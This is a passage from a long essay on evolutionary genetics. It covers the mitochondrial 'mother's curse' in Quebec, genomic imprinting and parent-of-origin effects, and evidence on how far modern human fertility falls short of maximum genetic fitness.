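The best human evidence comes from a mitochondrial variant that causes Leber's hereditary optic neuropathy, a disease that usually destroys central vision in early adulthood. In Quebec, about eight male carriers develop it for every female carrier who does. In *A "Fille du Roy" introduced the T14484C Leber hereditary optic neuropathy mutation*, Laberge, Jomphe and colleagues (2005) used genealogies to trace 11 of 13 patients, who had not known they were related, to a woman who married in Quebec City in 1669. She was one of several hundred women Louis XIV sent to the colony as brides, and six of her ten children were girls.

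Mitochondrial DNA follows the female line, so researchers can identify probable carriers who died centuries ago without testing their DNA. Milot and colleagues (2017) used this approach in *Mother's curse neutralizes natural selection against a human genetic disease* to follow the variant over 290 years. They found 2,038 carriers in records of more than five million people, as Emmanuel Milot explains in *The mother's curse, from flies to humans*. They then compared the fitness of carriers and the rest of the population, taking into account survival, the age at which people had children, and population growth.

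Male carriers had much lower fitness than other men and female carriers. The researchers calculated that if fathers rather than mothers had passed on the variant, it would have become 35.5% less common each generation. For a rare variant, this means male carriers had about 64.5% of the fitness of other men. Ten generations at that rate would leave the variant at little more than 1% of its original frequency. Instead, its predicted frequency rose slightly, though not significantly in statistical terms, because female carriers did at least as well as other women. About 1 in 2,000 people in Quebec have it today.

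Most of the loss came from boys dying in infancy, not from blind men having fewer children. This was unexpected because the disease usually appears much later, and doctors had not linked it to infant deaths. Poverty in the carrier families would not easily explain the result, because it should have harmed their daughters too. But the carriers shared the rest of their mitochondrial DNA, so another variant in it could have contributed.

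Noël's master's thesis, *Rôle de l'ADN mitochondrial dans l'adaptation au climat* (2020), supervised by Milot, found that infant mortality in preindustrial Quebec differed strongly between types of mitochondrial DNA and that the differences depended on the climate around the time of birth. The 35.5% figure may therefore not apply elsewhere, and it is probably too high for places where few infants die.

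### Wider effects on men's fertility

Leber's disease is rare. *Disorders of the Optic Nerve in Mitochondrial Cytopathies* gives figures from 1 in 31,000 people in the north of England to 1 in 50,000 in Finland. But many carriers never lose their sight, and *Oxidative Stress*, a review of optic nerve diseases, cites an Australian estimate of 1 in 800 that takes these carriers into account.

Mitochondrial variants could have a greater effect through sperm, which need a lot of energy to swim. Frank and Hurst suggested that a small loss of mitochondrial power could slow sperm while hardly affecting the rest of the body. Fred Hutch's *'Mother's Curse' mutation — harmful to males but not females — ID'd* (2016) describes a mitochondrial mutation in flies that reduces male fertility without harming females.

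*Investigating the Impact of a Curse* (Kyrgiafini, Giannoulis and colleagues, 2022) describes several human studies that link mitochondrial variants to poor sperm motility. But poor motility is only indirect evidence of fewer children, and no sperm study has tracked a variant's effects on reproduction over centuries, as the Quebec study did. The evidence from flies is also mixed. One experiment combined nine types of mitochondrial DNA with nine nuclear genomes and found that mitochondrial differences affected wing size more in males than in females. Another experiment, on a different fly species, found no clear tendency for mitochondrial differences to affect metabolism more in males.

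### Rough costs across a population

The simplest way to estimate how much a harm lowers a population's reproduction is to multiply the share of people affected by the share of their reproduction that they lose. For mobile DNA, the people affected include those who inherited insertions from earlier generations. An insertion that reduces its carriers' offspring by 1% lasts about 100 generations on average, while one that reduces them by half lasts about two. Over that time, each prevents about as many births as one person would have contributed. So if new harmful insertions appear as fast as selection removes old ones, the share of reproduction lost each generation is roughly the number of new harmful insertions per birth.

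Li and colleagues could place 50 of their new Alu insertions on a standard map of the human genome. Only one was in an exon of a protein-coding gene, and 13 were in introns of such genes. The table combines these proportions with the range of one insertion per 12 to 21 births.

| Source of harm | Calculation | Reproduction lost |
|---|---|---|
| Insertions in exons | 1/21 × 1/50 to 1/12 × 1/50 | 0.10–0.17% |
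| Insertions anywhere in protein-coding genes, if all are harmful | 1/12 × 14/50 | 2.3% |
| Leber variant in Quebec | 1/2,000 × 1/2 × 0.355 | 0.009% |
| Leber variants at the Australian frequency | 1/800 × 1/2 × 0.355 | 0.02% |
| Frank and Hurst's example of a variant that halves men's fertility | 1% × 1/2 × 0.5 | 0.25% |

The calculations for mitochondria include a factor of one half because they count only men's losses. They may overstate how many births are lost, since a woman may have children with another man if her partner is infertile or if the boy she would have married died.

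The least certain input for mobile DNA is the share of insertions that do harm. One exon insertion out of 50 is a very small sample. Gardner, Prigmore and colleagues found six exon insertions among their 9,738 patients, or 0.06%, which suggests that the range for exons is, if anything, too high. The figure of 2.3% is a deliberately pessimistic allowance for introns. Developmental disorders account for very little of the total. Even if 2% of children had a severe one and none of them reproduced, the 0.04% of cases caused by new insertions would reduce reproduction by only 0.0008%.

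Counts of births also miss embryos that die early. *A potential new mechanism for pregnancy loss* proposes that LINE-1 may cause some miscarriages. The 7.4 Alu insertions per 100 sperm exceed the 3.4 per 100 births that Borges-Monroy and colleagues estimated. If embryo deaths explained the whole gap, insertions would end about 4% of conceptions, and many of those couples could conceive again. But some of the gap may come from the studies' different methods and the men's ages, which had a median of 41 among the sperm donors and an average of about 33 among fathers in the family study. Li and colleagues found that their rate agreed with other estimates based on families and populations, which suggests that few embryos die from new insertions.

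The Quebec figure is better supported, but it covers only one variant in one historical population. The last row of the table uses hypothetical numbers that Frank and Hurst chose to illustrate their formula. They left open whether inherited mitochondrial mutations are common enough to be an important cause of infertility.

Not all of these losses are due to conflict. LINE-1 insertions are, because LINE-1 gains from copying itself while other genes are harmed. However, a copy gains nothing by breaking a gene, and it disappears if the child who carries it leaves no descendants. Old copies can also cause harm after they have stopped moving, because similar sequences sometimes line up wrongly and produce deletions or duplications. This is ordinary mutation, and the table does not include it.

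Mitochondrial harm to men also begins as ordinary mutation. A man's mitochondrial genes neither gain nor lose when he has fewer children, as the earlier table of forgone children showed, although Milot calls the mother's curse a form of conflict within the genome. Under Gardner and Ubeda's test, a variant that harms men is in conflict with nuclear genes only if it also benefits women or leaves more resources for female relatives. There is only weak evidence that the Quebec variant helped the women who carried it.

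## Imprinted genes and their effects on human growth and behaviour

Damage from mobile elements and mitochondrial variants can make people infertile, but it doesn't explain why healthy people would want fewer children. Imprinted genes are a more promising candidate, because they influence growth, appetite and infant behaviour when working normally, and many are active in the brain.

Imprinting begins in the cells that make eggs and sperm, which attach chemical marks to certain genes. In the child, the marks turn down or silence one of the two copies, so some genes are active only when inherited from the father and others only when inherited from the mother. The child's own eggs or sperm later receive new marks, so a copy that a woman got from her father reaches her children as a maternal copy.

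Silencing one copy of a gene is risky, because a mutation in the other copy can leave a person with no working copy. Haig's kinship theory explains why selection might favour silencing despite this risk.

### Why the two copies differ

The theory builds on the conflict over maternal care described earlier. If a mother has children with more than one man, selection on a child's paternal genes favours taking more from her than selection on its maternal genes does. The size of the disagreement depends on how often mothers change partners. If 80% of a mother's other children share the child's father, the child's average relatedness to them is 0.5 for maternal genes, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for paternal genes and 0.45 for the individual. Suppose x units of extra care raise the child's reproduction by 0.9√x and lower that of the other children by x. The best amount of extra care is then 0.81 for maternal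 genes, 1.27 for paternal genes and 1 for the individual. If all the children had the same father, the three values would be identical.

Suppose that the care a child extracts equals the combined output of its two copies of a growth-promoting gene, and that each copy initially produces 0.5. A mutation that cuts the maternal copy's output to 0.31 can spread because it lowers the total to 0.81. A mutation that raises the paternal copy's output to 0.96 can then spread because it raises the total to 1.27. Selection again favours less output from the maternal copy, but that output cannot fall below zero. The maternal copy ends up silent, and the paternal copy produces 1.27 by itself. Haig calls this principle "the loudest voice prevails".

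The child now takes 27% more care than the individual optimum, but its inclusive fitness gain from the care is only 1.6% smaller, because a small overshoot reduces the gain very little. The loss grows quickly as the two sides' optima move apart. In the earlier example of a person who helps maternal half-siblings, the best amount of help was 4 for maternal genes and 1 for the individual. If maternal genes determined the amount, the excess would cancel all of the individual's gain from helping.

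For a gene that restrains growth, the same reasoning predicts that the paternal copy will be silent and the maternal copy active. If genes that promote growth and genes that restrain it affect the same trait, neither kind necessarily prevails. Each gene's output can rise until making more would do more harm than good, and the trait may settle near the individual optimum while the body makes large amounts of two products whose effects cancel out.

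### Growth in mice

Two mouse genes fit this description closely. *Igf2* makes a hormone that promotes growth by stimulating cell division, and *Igf2r* makes a receptor that binds the hormone and breaks it down. In most fetal tissues, only the paternal copy of *Igf2* and the maternal copy of *Igf2r* are active.

In experiments in the early 1990s, mice with a broken paternal copy of *Igf2* weighed about 60% as much as normal mice at birth, while a broken maternal copy made no difference. Mice with a broken maternal copy of *Igf2r* were roughly 25–30% heavier than normal, and most died around birth. In *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?* (2016), the philosopher David Spurrett quotes the biologists Austin Burt and Robert Trivers, who think evenly matched sides should produce strong opposing effects with little net result.

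The experiments measure what happens when the gene on one side of the conflict fails. They do not show how far a normal mouse is from its individual optimum, and that distance could be large or zero. Humans also have only one side of this conflict, because primates do not imprint *Igf2r*.

Other experiments changed the balance of maternal and paternal DNA across the whole genome. A mouse embryo whose DNA comes entirely from males or entirely from females dies, but researchers can mix some of its cells into a normal embryo. Spurrett describes work by Keverne and colleagues in which mice with extra all-paternal cells had larger bodies and smaller brains than normal mice, and mice with extra all-maternal cells had smaller bodies and larger brains. The all-paternal cells contributed more to the hypothalamus, which helps control hunger and sex, and the all-maternal cells contributed more to the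 cortex.

The kinship theory predicts the difference in body size but makes no obvious prediction about the brain. Haig himself wrote that biologists knew too little about this pattern to offer more than "wild speculations".

### Prader–Willi and Angelman syndromes

Two human disorders show how behaviour changes when one parent's contribution to a cluster of genes on chromosome 15 is missing. Children with Prader–Willi syndrome lack the active paternal genes in the cluster because the father's copy has a deletion, both copies of the chromosome came from the mother, or the genes carry the wrong chemical marks. Children with Angelman syndrome lack the active maternal contribution for the corresponding reasons. Each disorder affects roughly one person in 10,000 to 30,000.

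Infants with Prader–Willi syndrome tend to be small and sleepy, with a weak cry and poor suckling. According to Spurrett, infants with Angelman syndrome tend to be heavier at birth and to wake, smile and laugh often. This broadly matches the theory, because the infants with Prader–Willi syndrome, who lack the paternal genes, demand less of their mothers.

Other symptoms are harder to explain this way. Many infants with Angelman syndrome also have trouble feeding. After weaning, children with Prader–Willi syndrome become extremely hungry and often obese, although they still lack the paternal genes that should favour taking more. Haig and Wharton suggested in 2003 that their appetite changes because the source of food changes. An infant who sucks harder takes more milk from its mother, but an older child with a large appetite for other foods may need less from her. This is plausible, but the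 explanation was proposed after doctors already knew about the symptoms.

Infant sleep affects the mother's fertility because frequent suckling at night tends to delay her next ovulation. *Troubled sleep* therefore interprets night waking as a way for infants to postpone the birth of a sibling. Paternal genes would gain more from this delay than maternal genes if the next child might have a different father. This fits the wakefulness of infants with Angelman syndrome and the sleepiness of those with Prader–Willi syndrome.

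Still, both disorders cause cognitive deficits, and a deletion can remove several genes at once, so a symptom may show what happens in a damaged brain rather than what the missing genes normally do. The disorders are also too rare to matter much for a population's fertility. Even if each affected one person in 10,000 and none of these people had children, reproduction would fall by about 0.02%.

### Effects in the general population

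Imprinting could have weaker effects on everyone else. Researchers look for these effects by comparing people who inherited a variant from their father with people who inherited it from their mother. Most large genetic databases do not record which parent a variant came from, and few include the parents' DNA.

Hofmeister, Cavinato and colleagues (2025), in *Parent-of-origin effects on complex traits in up to 236,781 individuals*, inferred which parent each stretch of a person's DNA came from by using relatives other than the parents. They sorted the relatives of each person in the UK Biobank into the mother's side and the father's side. Shared mitochondrial DNA pointed to the mother's side, as did shared stretches of the X chromosome in men. For siblings, they used the places where chromosomes had swapped segments, because these differ between eggs and sperm. The method assigned parental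 origin for 109,385 people, and it was right about 98% of the time among those whose parents' DNA was available for checking.

Researchers tested 59 traits, mainly body measurements and markers of metabolism in the blood, and found more than 30 parent-of-origin effects. In over a third of these, the same variant raised a trait if it came from one parent and lowered it if it came from the other. Data from Estonia and Norway confirmed 87% of the testable associations.

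The effects are small, as these examples show. The first two columns of figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people typically differ. The last column roughly estimates the share of the variation between people that depends on which parent the variant came from. It is the square of the test statistic divided by the number of people.

| Trait | Effect if from the father | Effect if from the mother | Variation explained by parental origin |
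|---|---|---|---|
| Height (variant near *IGF2*) | −0.055 | +0.034 | 0.03% |
| Height (variant near *KCNQ1*) | −0.023 | −0.183 | 0.05% |
| Triglycerides, a type of blood fat | −0.023 | +0.033 | 0.03% |
| Arm fat percentage | +0.035 | −0.043 | 0.03% |
| HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar | +0.050 | −0.028 | 0.07% |

The largest effect in the table, −0.183, is a height difference of between one and two centimetres. The others are a few hundredths of a standard deviation, though some could still matter medically. The variant that affects HbA1c also affects type 2 diabetes, and people who inherited the variant from their father have 25% higher odds of the disease than those who inherited it from their mother.

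Birth weight is the trait closest to the original theory, but the UK data confirmed none of the eight previously reported effects on it. They did confirm eight of ten effects on other traits. The Norwegian data gave more support for effects on early growth. In children from six weeks to eight years old, one of the height variants had opposite effects depending on which parent it came from.

Hofmeister and colleagues interpret the opposing effects as support for parental conflict, partly because parent-of-origin effects were concentrated in growth and metabolism. But the directions of the effects alone are weak evidence, because if one variant lowers height when it comes from the father, the alternative variant at the same site must raise it. The result therefore does not show that paternal genes in general make people taller.

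Opposing effects may also arise without conflict between genes. The triglyceride variant appears to alter the activity of two neighbouring genes, *MEST*, which is active when it comes from the father, and *KLF14*, which is active when it comes from the mother. If both genes affect triglycerides, the variant could have opposite effects depending on which parent it came from.

A small share of variation does not prove that conflict has had little effect, either. If everyone has a silent maternal copy of *IGF2*, the silencing could change everyone's growth by the same amount. The UK study measures differences between people, but the size of the conflict depends on how far the average person is from the individual optimum, which researchers can't measure without knowing that optimum.

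### How widespread imprinting may be

A scan for individual variants can miss thousands of weak effects, but researchers can estimate the share of a trait's variation that these effects explain together. In *Partitioning Phenotypic Variance Due to Parent-of-Origin Effects Using Genomic Relatedness Matrices*, Laurin, Cuellar-Partida and colleagues (2017) estimated this share for 36 traits in up to 4,753 British children. None of the estimates was as much as two standard errors from zero. They averaged about 2% of the variation, but the study had too few children to measure a share that small. For height, the standard error was 8 percentage points.

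A much larger study suggests that the combined effects are real. In *Separating direct, indirect, and parent-of-origin genetic effects in the human population*, Krätschmer, Hegemann and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,000 Estonian and Norwegian families of a mother, father and child. They divided genetic influences on height, body mass index and school test scores into the effects of the child's own DNA, the effects of the parents' DNA through the environment the parents create, and parent-of-origin effects.

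In the 2025 preprint of the study, the child's own DNA accounted for between 63% and 88% of the heritability, depending on the trait and the country. The remaining 12–37% included parent-of-origin effects and the parents' influence on the child's environment. The preprint reported that parent-of-origin effects were greater than zero for all three traits, but its abstract gave no separate figure for them. In *Human Traits Beyond Inherited Genes* (2026), an announcement from ISTA, the Austrian institute where much of the team works, study leader Matthew Robinson said that imprinting "may be widespread in humans" and called this surprising.

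This is compatible with the UK results if there are many effects too small to find individually. But *A quantitative genetic model for indirect genetic effects and genomic imprinting* (Krätschmer and Robinson, 2026) explains that parental influence can easily look like imprinting. Suppose a variant leads mothers to feed their children more but has no effect in the child's own body. Children who inherited the variant from their mother all have a mother who carries it, while those who inherited it from their father may not. The first group will therefore be heavier on average, just as if the variant had a stronger effect when it came from the mother.

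The family study tried to separate the two by including the DNA that parents did not pass on. Hofmeister and colleagues did a similar check for height and body mass index in the Norwegian children and found that the mother's untransmitted DNA did not explain the effects. They could not rule out parental influence on the other traits.

In *Abundant Parent-of-origin Effect eQTL*, Guan, Huan and Levy (2025) studied blood from members of 1,477 families and reported parent-of-origin effects on the activity of more than 2,000 genes, mostly far from any known imprinted gene. Many of the genes qualified because a variant had a statistically significant effect when it came from one parent but not when it came from the other. That can happen by chance even if the two effects are equal, so Hofmeister and colleagues required the difference between the effects to be significant. The journal eLife, in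 its assessment of the blood study, rated the statistical support for classifying these effects as "incomplete".

Even a real parent-of-origin effect does not have to come from an imprinted gene that evolved through conflict. Guan and colleagues cite experiments in which ordinary mouse genes showed such effects because they interacted with imprinted ones. So even if we found many of these effects, we would not know in how many of them maternal and paternal genes had different interests.

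A similar dispute concerns how many genes are imprinted in the brain. In 2010, Gregg and colleagues, who included Haig, reported parent-of-origin effects at more than 1,300 places in the genome in the mouse brain, when biologists knew of only about 100 imprinted mouse genes. DeVeale, van der Kooy and Babak re-examined the claim in 2012 and concluded that most of the new cases were false positives, caused by technical and biological variation between samples. Later work has added some genes to the list, but far fewer than 1,300. The brain is still one of the main places where imprinted genes are active, so they could still affect behaviour even if there are fewer of them than Gregg and colleagues reported.

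### Inner conflict

Some biologists have suggested that people can feel these conflicts. Hamilton wondered whether they might explain why agonizing decisions feel like civil war. Trivers wrote that we "literally have a paternal self and a maternal self". Haig, who developed the idea in most detail, asked why some choices take effort if the brain evolved to compute fitness and choose the best option. He suggested that some inner conflict is only apparent, some reflects the limits of adaptation, and the rest might be real disagreement about goals between different agents in the mind.

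Spurrett argues that this combines the claim that a person's tendencies may not serve the interests of the genome as a whole with the claim that those tendencies will be inconsistent with each other. Only the first follows from genetic conflict. If paternal genes make an infant cry more and maternal genes make it cry less, the infant still has some definite tendency to cry. That tendency may differ from the individual optimum, but it is not inconsistent, just as an embryo under opposing influences on growth still has only one size.

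Spurrett applies the same reasoning to how the brain makes decisions. An imprinted gene might strengthen a desire, weaken it or perhaps add a new one. Any of these would change the person's preferences without creating a second self that has its own. Opposed systems in the brain don't have to serve opposed interests either. For example, the body has separate sensors for heat and cold, but no part of it benefits from being too cold.

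Spurrett accepts a weaker version of Haig's idea, that imprinted genes could change the balance between the brain's existing, partly separate systems for choosing what to do. Haig speculated that reason might correspond roughly to the cortex, where the all-maternal cells collected in mice, and passion to the hypothalamus, where the all-paternal cells collected. If maternal genes gained from behaviour that the cortex promotes, and paternal genes from behaviour that the hypothalamus promotes, selection could favour imprinted genes that enlarged one of these regions. Nobody has shown that the two sets of genes benefit in these ways.

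I find Spurrett's distinction convincing, and it implies that how a choice feels doesn't show whether genetic conflict shaped it. A woman who is torn between her career and a third child might have no genetic conflict over the decision. Genetic conflict could, in principle, have shaped the preferences of a man who has never wanted children and never doubted it. We have to ask which genes would gain from the choice.

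### Which motives the theory predicts

The table applies the kinship theory to several kinds of behaviour, assuming that mothers and fathers sometimes have children with other partners.

| Behaviour | Maternal genes gain from | Paternal genes gain from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An infant's suckling and crying | Less | More | Some support from Prader–Willi syndrome |
| An infant's waking at night | Less | More | Some support from both syndromes |
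| Generosity to half-siblings with the same mother | More | Less | Mainly theory |
| Generosity to half-siblings with the same father | Less | More | Mainly theory |
| Having a child, with no effect on other relatives | More | More | Follows from the 50:50 rule |

The predictions for adults also apply to neighbours if one sex leaves home more often than the other, as in the earlier model of males competing over females. Such conflicts could affect loyalty, sharing and willingness to take risks for a group.

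When contraception benefits no relatives, however, it reduces the transmission of all an adult's autosomal genes equally, as the earlier table of forgone children showed. Silencing one of the two copies does not change this. Selection therefore does not favour maternal or paternal copies that promote childlessness for its own sake, however strong the effects of imprinted genes are.

Conflict among genes could reduce fertility indirectly if people had fewer children in order to help relatives on one side of the family. A gene that caused this should affect family size differently depending on which parent it came from, and its carriers should be unusually helpful to those relatives. Researchers could look for both patterns in large databases, but the UK study concentrated on body and blood measurements rather than family size. The closest evidence is a study, cited by Laurin and colleagues,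 that found parent-of-origin effects on the age at which girls have their first period. That age affects when a woman can start having children, but not how many she wants.

The theory does predict conflict over the birth of an infant's next sibling. Suckling at night works as a mild contraceptive for the mother, and exhausted parents may decide that one child is enough. Either effect could benefit the genes the infant inherited from its father. This conflict could explain why parents stop having children, but not why other people have none.

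## How far human reproduction falls short of genetic fitness

Most people today have far fewer children than they could. The size of the shortfall depends on whether we compare their number of children with the number people raised in the past, the number that would leave the most descendants, or the number that sperm and egg donation now allow.

### Births and surviving children

In 2024, women had an average of 2.2 children worldwide, down from about five in the 1960s, according to the United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025). More than two-thirds of people live in countries where the average is below 2.1, the replacement level at which a population with low mortality eventually stops growing or shrinking. The average is below 1.0 in China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine.

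The UN expects global fertility to reach 2.1 births per woman in 2050. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think humanity is probably below replacement already, according to their paper's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They disagree with the UN partly about the replacement threshold, which they put nearer 2.20 for the whole world because more children die in poor countries, as IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* explains.

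The United States had 53.1 births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 in 2025, according to the CDC's *U.S. Births down 1% in 2025* (2026). A woman who gave birth at that rate for 30 years would have about 1.6 children.

Comparing births alone exaggerates the change, because many children used to die. According to *Divergent selection on, but no genetic conflict over, female and male timing*, women in pre-industrial Finland who had any children had 3.7 on average, but only 65% of children lived to 15. *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival* (Lawson, Alvergne and Gibson, 2012) gives figures for more recent high-fertility populations in 27 African countries. The table combines these sources with the US figure and a Swedish study described in the next part. The last column is births multiplied by survival.

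| Population | Children born | Share who survived | Surviving children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers in pre-industrial Finland | 3.7 | 65% (to age 15) | 2.4 |
| Swedish parents born 1915–1929 | 2.3 | nearly all | about 2.3 |
| Women in Niger, 2006 | 7.3 | at least 78% (to age 5) | at least 5.7 |
| Women in Zimbabwe, 2006 | 3.3 | 94% (to age 5) | 3.1 |
| Women in the United States, 2025 | about 1.6 | nearly all | about 1.6 |

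The first two rows leave out people without children. Including them lowers the Swedish average to 1.7, which implies that about a quarter of that generation had no children, counting those who died young.

Swedish parents in the twentieth century thus raised about as many children as Finnish mothers had before industrialization. This is a low standard, because a slowly growing population has only a little over two surviving children per woman, however hard people try to have more. The Finnish mothers lost a third of their children to causes they could do little about, while the Swedish parents lost very few and had more food and money. According to *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, falling fertility puzzles evolutionary biologists because animals usually have more offspring when resources are plentiful.

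Niger is a better guide to what is possible. Women there were raising at least 5.7 children to the age of five, with far fewer resources than Americans have. Americans fall about 70% short of that figure. This rough estimate may be too low, because Americans could afford to raise more children than people in Niger, or too high, because not everyone has the option of raising that many. The United Nations notes that people in low-fertility countries tend to have fewer children than they want, and that more of them remain childless than intended to.

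Helping relatives can't explain a low average number of children, although some individuals may make up for having few children this way. If childless aunts and uncles enabled their siblings to have more children, those children would already be counted in the birth figures.

Contraceptive use is the clearest sign that much of the shortfall is deliberate. In the mid-2000s, 63% of married women in Latin America and 61% in Asia used modern contraceptives, compared with 18% in sub-Saharan Africa, according to figures that Lawson and colleagues cite.

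### Do small families leave more descendants?

The main argument that small families could still maximize genetic fitness is that they let parents invest more in each child. If two well-educated children prosper and have large families, their parents might end up with more descendants than a couple who had five children. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* explains that modern economies could encourage this investment because children no longer earn their keep and need years of schooling to prepare for skilled work.

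For two children to produce more grandchildren than four, though, the two must have, on average, more than twice as many children each as the four.

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested the idea in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, using a sample of 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. The sample was representative of Sweden in infant mortality and fertility, though somewhat more urban. The researchers had records of how many children each person's parents had and the occupation of the head of the household. They used national registers to trace all the sample's descendants born by the end of 2009. By then, essentially all the children and grandchildren had been born, but great-grandchildren were still being born.

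The researchers recorded school marks, university attendance and family income for three generations, starting with the original sample. They also recorded whether people lived to 16, married before 40 and had children.

Growing up in a small family improved social position. People with no more than one sibling had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher than people from families of seven or more, and incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher. The advantage was greatest in families that were already well off, perhaps because only they could pay for extras such as tutoring. It lasted for generations but weakened. The parents' family size explained 2.0% of the variation in education among their children, 1.1% among their grandchildren and 0.3% among their great-grandchildren.

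This success did not lead to more descendants. Grandchildren and great-grandchildren from lines that began with a small family were no more likely to survive or marry than those from lines that began with a larger one, and they had no more children.

To compare long-term reproductive success, Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each living descendant would have at 2009 Swedish birth and death rates. They multiplied this by the descendant's relatedness to the person in the original sample and added up the products. A young grandchild who could expect 1.6 children, for example, would add 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.4. This total rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children a person had, without leveling off even for the largest families, so the number of children that maximized it was far above the average of 1.7.

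The number of children a person had accounted for 71% of the variation in this estimate, and the number of grandchildren for 94%. A count of children is therefore a fairly good guide to long-term fitness in a modern population, which is useful for other research because few studies can follow a family for a century.

The study did not randomize family size, so people who had many children may already have been healthier or richer, which would hide some of the drawbacks of a large family. The measure also leaves out help to siblings and their children. Sweden's welfare state may have protected children in large families from disadvantages they would face elsewhere. But earlier studies of men in Albuquerque, US military personnel and German physicians found similar results over a single generation.

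In some populations, larger families do have drawbacks for fitness. Lynch's *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* (2016) used two centuries of genealogy and found that each additional sibling lowered a person's fitness, by an amount that changed over time with conditions. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa's *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (2008) found diminishing returns to extra births in pre-industrial Finland, but only in families without land.

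Small families do not necessarily produce the most grandchildren, even if people with more siblings have fewer children themselves. If each additional sibling reduces the number of children a person has by 5% of what an only child would have, the number of grandchildren keeps rising until a couple has ten or eleven children. Two children would produce more grandchildren than three only if the reduction per sibling exceeded 25%.

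Lawson and colleagues analysed 163,827 births from African surveys and found that each additional birth to a mother reduced each of her children's odds of surviving to age five by 14%. About 86% of children survived that long. If a mother of five had a sixth child and survival fell from 86% to 84%, she would still have more surviving children on average, 5.0 instead of 4.3.

Lawson and colleagues calculated that better-off mothers in Mali would have the most surviving children with about 14 births, and the poorest mothers with about 19. Fewer than 5% of the mothers in the surveys had more than ten, so these figures extend well beyond the data. They are also probably too high. Even populations without contraception rarely average more than eight births per woman, and Lawson and colleagues conclude that pregnancy and child-rearing must have other drawbacks that they did not measure. One study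 of the Dogon of Mali found that 83% of women had about the number of births that maximized the number of children who reached age ten.

This research makes the quality defence unconvincing for modern rich countries, even though the best family size is uncertain. Some theories of small families accept this. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan argues that people evolved to balance having children against gaining wealth and status, because these used to improve their children's chances of surviving and reproducing. In a modern economy, the same tendency leads parents to keep investing in each child after further investment has stopped increasing their number of descendants. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, a review of evolutionary explanations, lists Kaplan's theory among those that treat low fertility as not adaptive.

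### Sperm and egg donation

Donation lets people have genetic children without raising them. A man with two children at home and ten more through a sperm bank has six times the genetic fitness he would have without donating, and donating takes little time or money. He could also increase the number of copies of his genes by persuading a brother to donate. By the earlier figures for relatedness, ten children born from the brother's sperm would carry, on average, as many copies of the man's autosomal genes as five children of his own.

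Women could gain too, though egg donation requires a medical procedure. In a comment on Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Ben Pace estimated that a woman could historically have had at most about 50 children, one every nine months for her whole reproductive life. He suspected that many women could now have 50 to 100 by having their eggs removed and finding other women to carry the pregnancies, and that a few could have tens of thousands. These figures are guesses, but the supply of eggs would not be the limit, since a woman has hundreds of thousands.

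Shoshannah Tekofsky, who writes about AI, replied that such a woman would face a severe backlash. She might break the law, surrogates might refuse to work for her, and other people might shun her children. This is a good objection to hiring surrogates on a large scale, but a much weaker one to ordinary donation, which is legal in many countries and leaves the children with parents who wanted them.

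Each child has one genetic father, so if all men donated sperm, the average man would have no more children than before unless women had more pregnancies. The option to donate therefore shows that each man, considered separately, falls far short of his maximum genetic fitness, but not that men as a group do.

If many men wanted to spread their genes as widely as possible, they would compete to donate to sperm banks. Yet sperm banks pay their donors, as Yudkowsky and Soares pointed out. Payment does not prove that nobody would donate for free, since banks reject many volunteers and donating takes time. But paying donors would make little sense if most men valued an extra genetic child even a fraction as much as they value the children they raise. Some men do go to extremes to donate, but they make the news partly because they are so unusual.

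### Status and children

People also spend much of their lives pursuing status. If status no longer leads to children, this effort looks wasted in terms of genetic fitness, which raises the question of how much status led to children in the past.

von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, combined 288 results from 46 studies. Some of these measured status by strength or hunting skill, and others by wealth or political influence. Men with higher status had greater reproductive success, with an overall correlation of 0.19. The link was about as strong among foragers (0.18) as among farmers who used ploughs (0.18), and it did not depend much on how researchers measured status.

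In small-scale societies, the correlation between men's status and their reproductive success was 0.19, so status accounted for less than 4% of the differences between men. Among other primates, the correlation between rank and mating success was much higher, at 0.80.

High status gave men more wives, affairs and births, but had less effect on whether their children survived. Among the Tsimane of Amazonian Bolivia, *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* distinguishes dominance, the ability to win fights, from prestige, the respect a man earns through skill or character. Both were associated with more children within marriage and more affairs, but only prestige was associated with fewer deaths among the children. Prestigious men also married women who started having children earlier.

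In modern countries, status still seems to help men have children, though modestly. Von Rueden and Jaeggi cite several studies in which richer men had more children, largely because more of the poorer men had none. Similarly, in the Uppsala records, people whose parents had high-status jobs had 0.16 standard deviations more children than those whose parents were unskilled manual workers. The difference was greater for sons because so many low-status men were childless.

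Conscription records provide similar evidence about cognitive ability, which helps men gain status. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compares brothers, which removes the effects of growing up in different families. Men in the lowest category of cognitive ability had 0.58 fewer children than their brothers of average ability, while men in the highest category had only 0.14 more.

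Among women, higher social position can instead go with having fewer children. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* reports this pattern in a group of Chilean women past childbearing age. This may be changing, since Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent fall in fertility has been concentrated among poorer and less educated women.

We therefore shouldn't count all status-seeking as a departure from fitness. An unemployed man who finds a job probably improves his chances of becoming a father. But a lawyer who puts off a third child to make partner will probably have fewer descendants, and the Uppsala results suggest that the children's better prospects will not make up for it.

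### What people would accept

Soares's post is about motives, and uses imaginary offers to separate them from the outcomes covered by the evidence so far. One offer would replace your enjoyment of art with calculations of fitness, as the earlier offer would for food. It would also make you more attractive, in case losing your taste for art might put off potential partners.

Soares then proposes a more extreme trade, in which you would be killed and your atoms turned into an entity that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. Someone who cared only about genetic fitness would consider this almost the best offer imaginable. Soares would refuse it, and presumably so would nearly everyone else.

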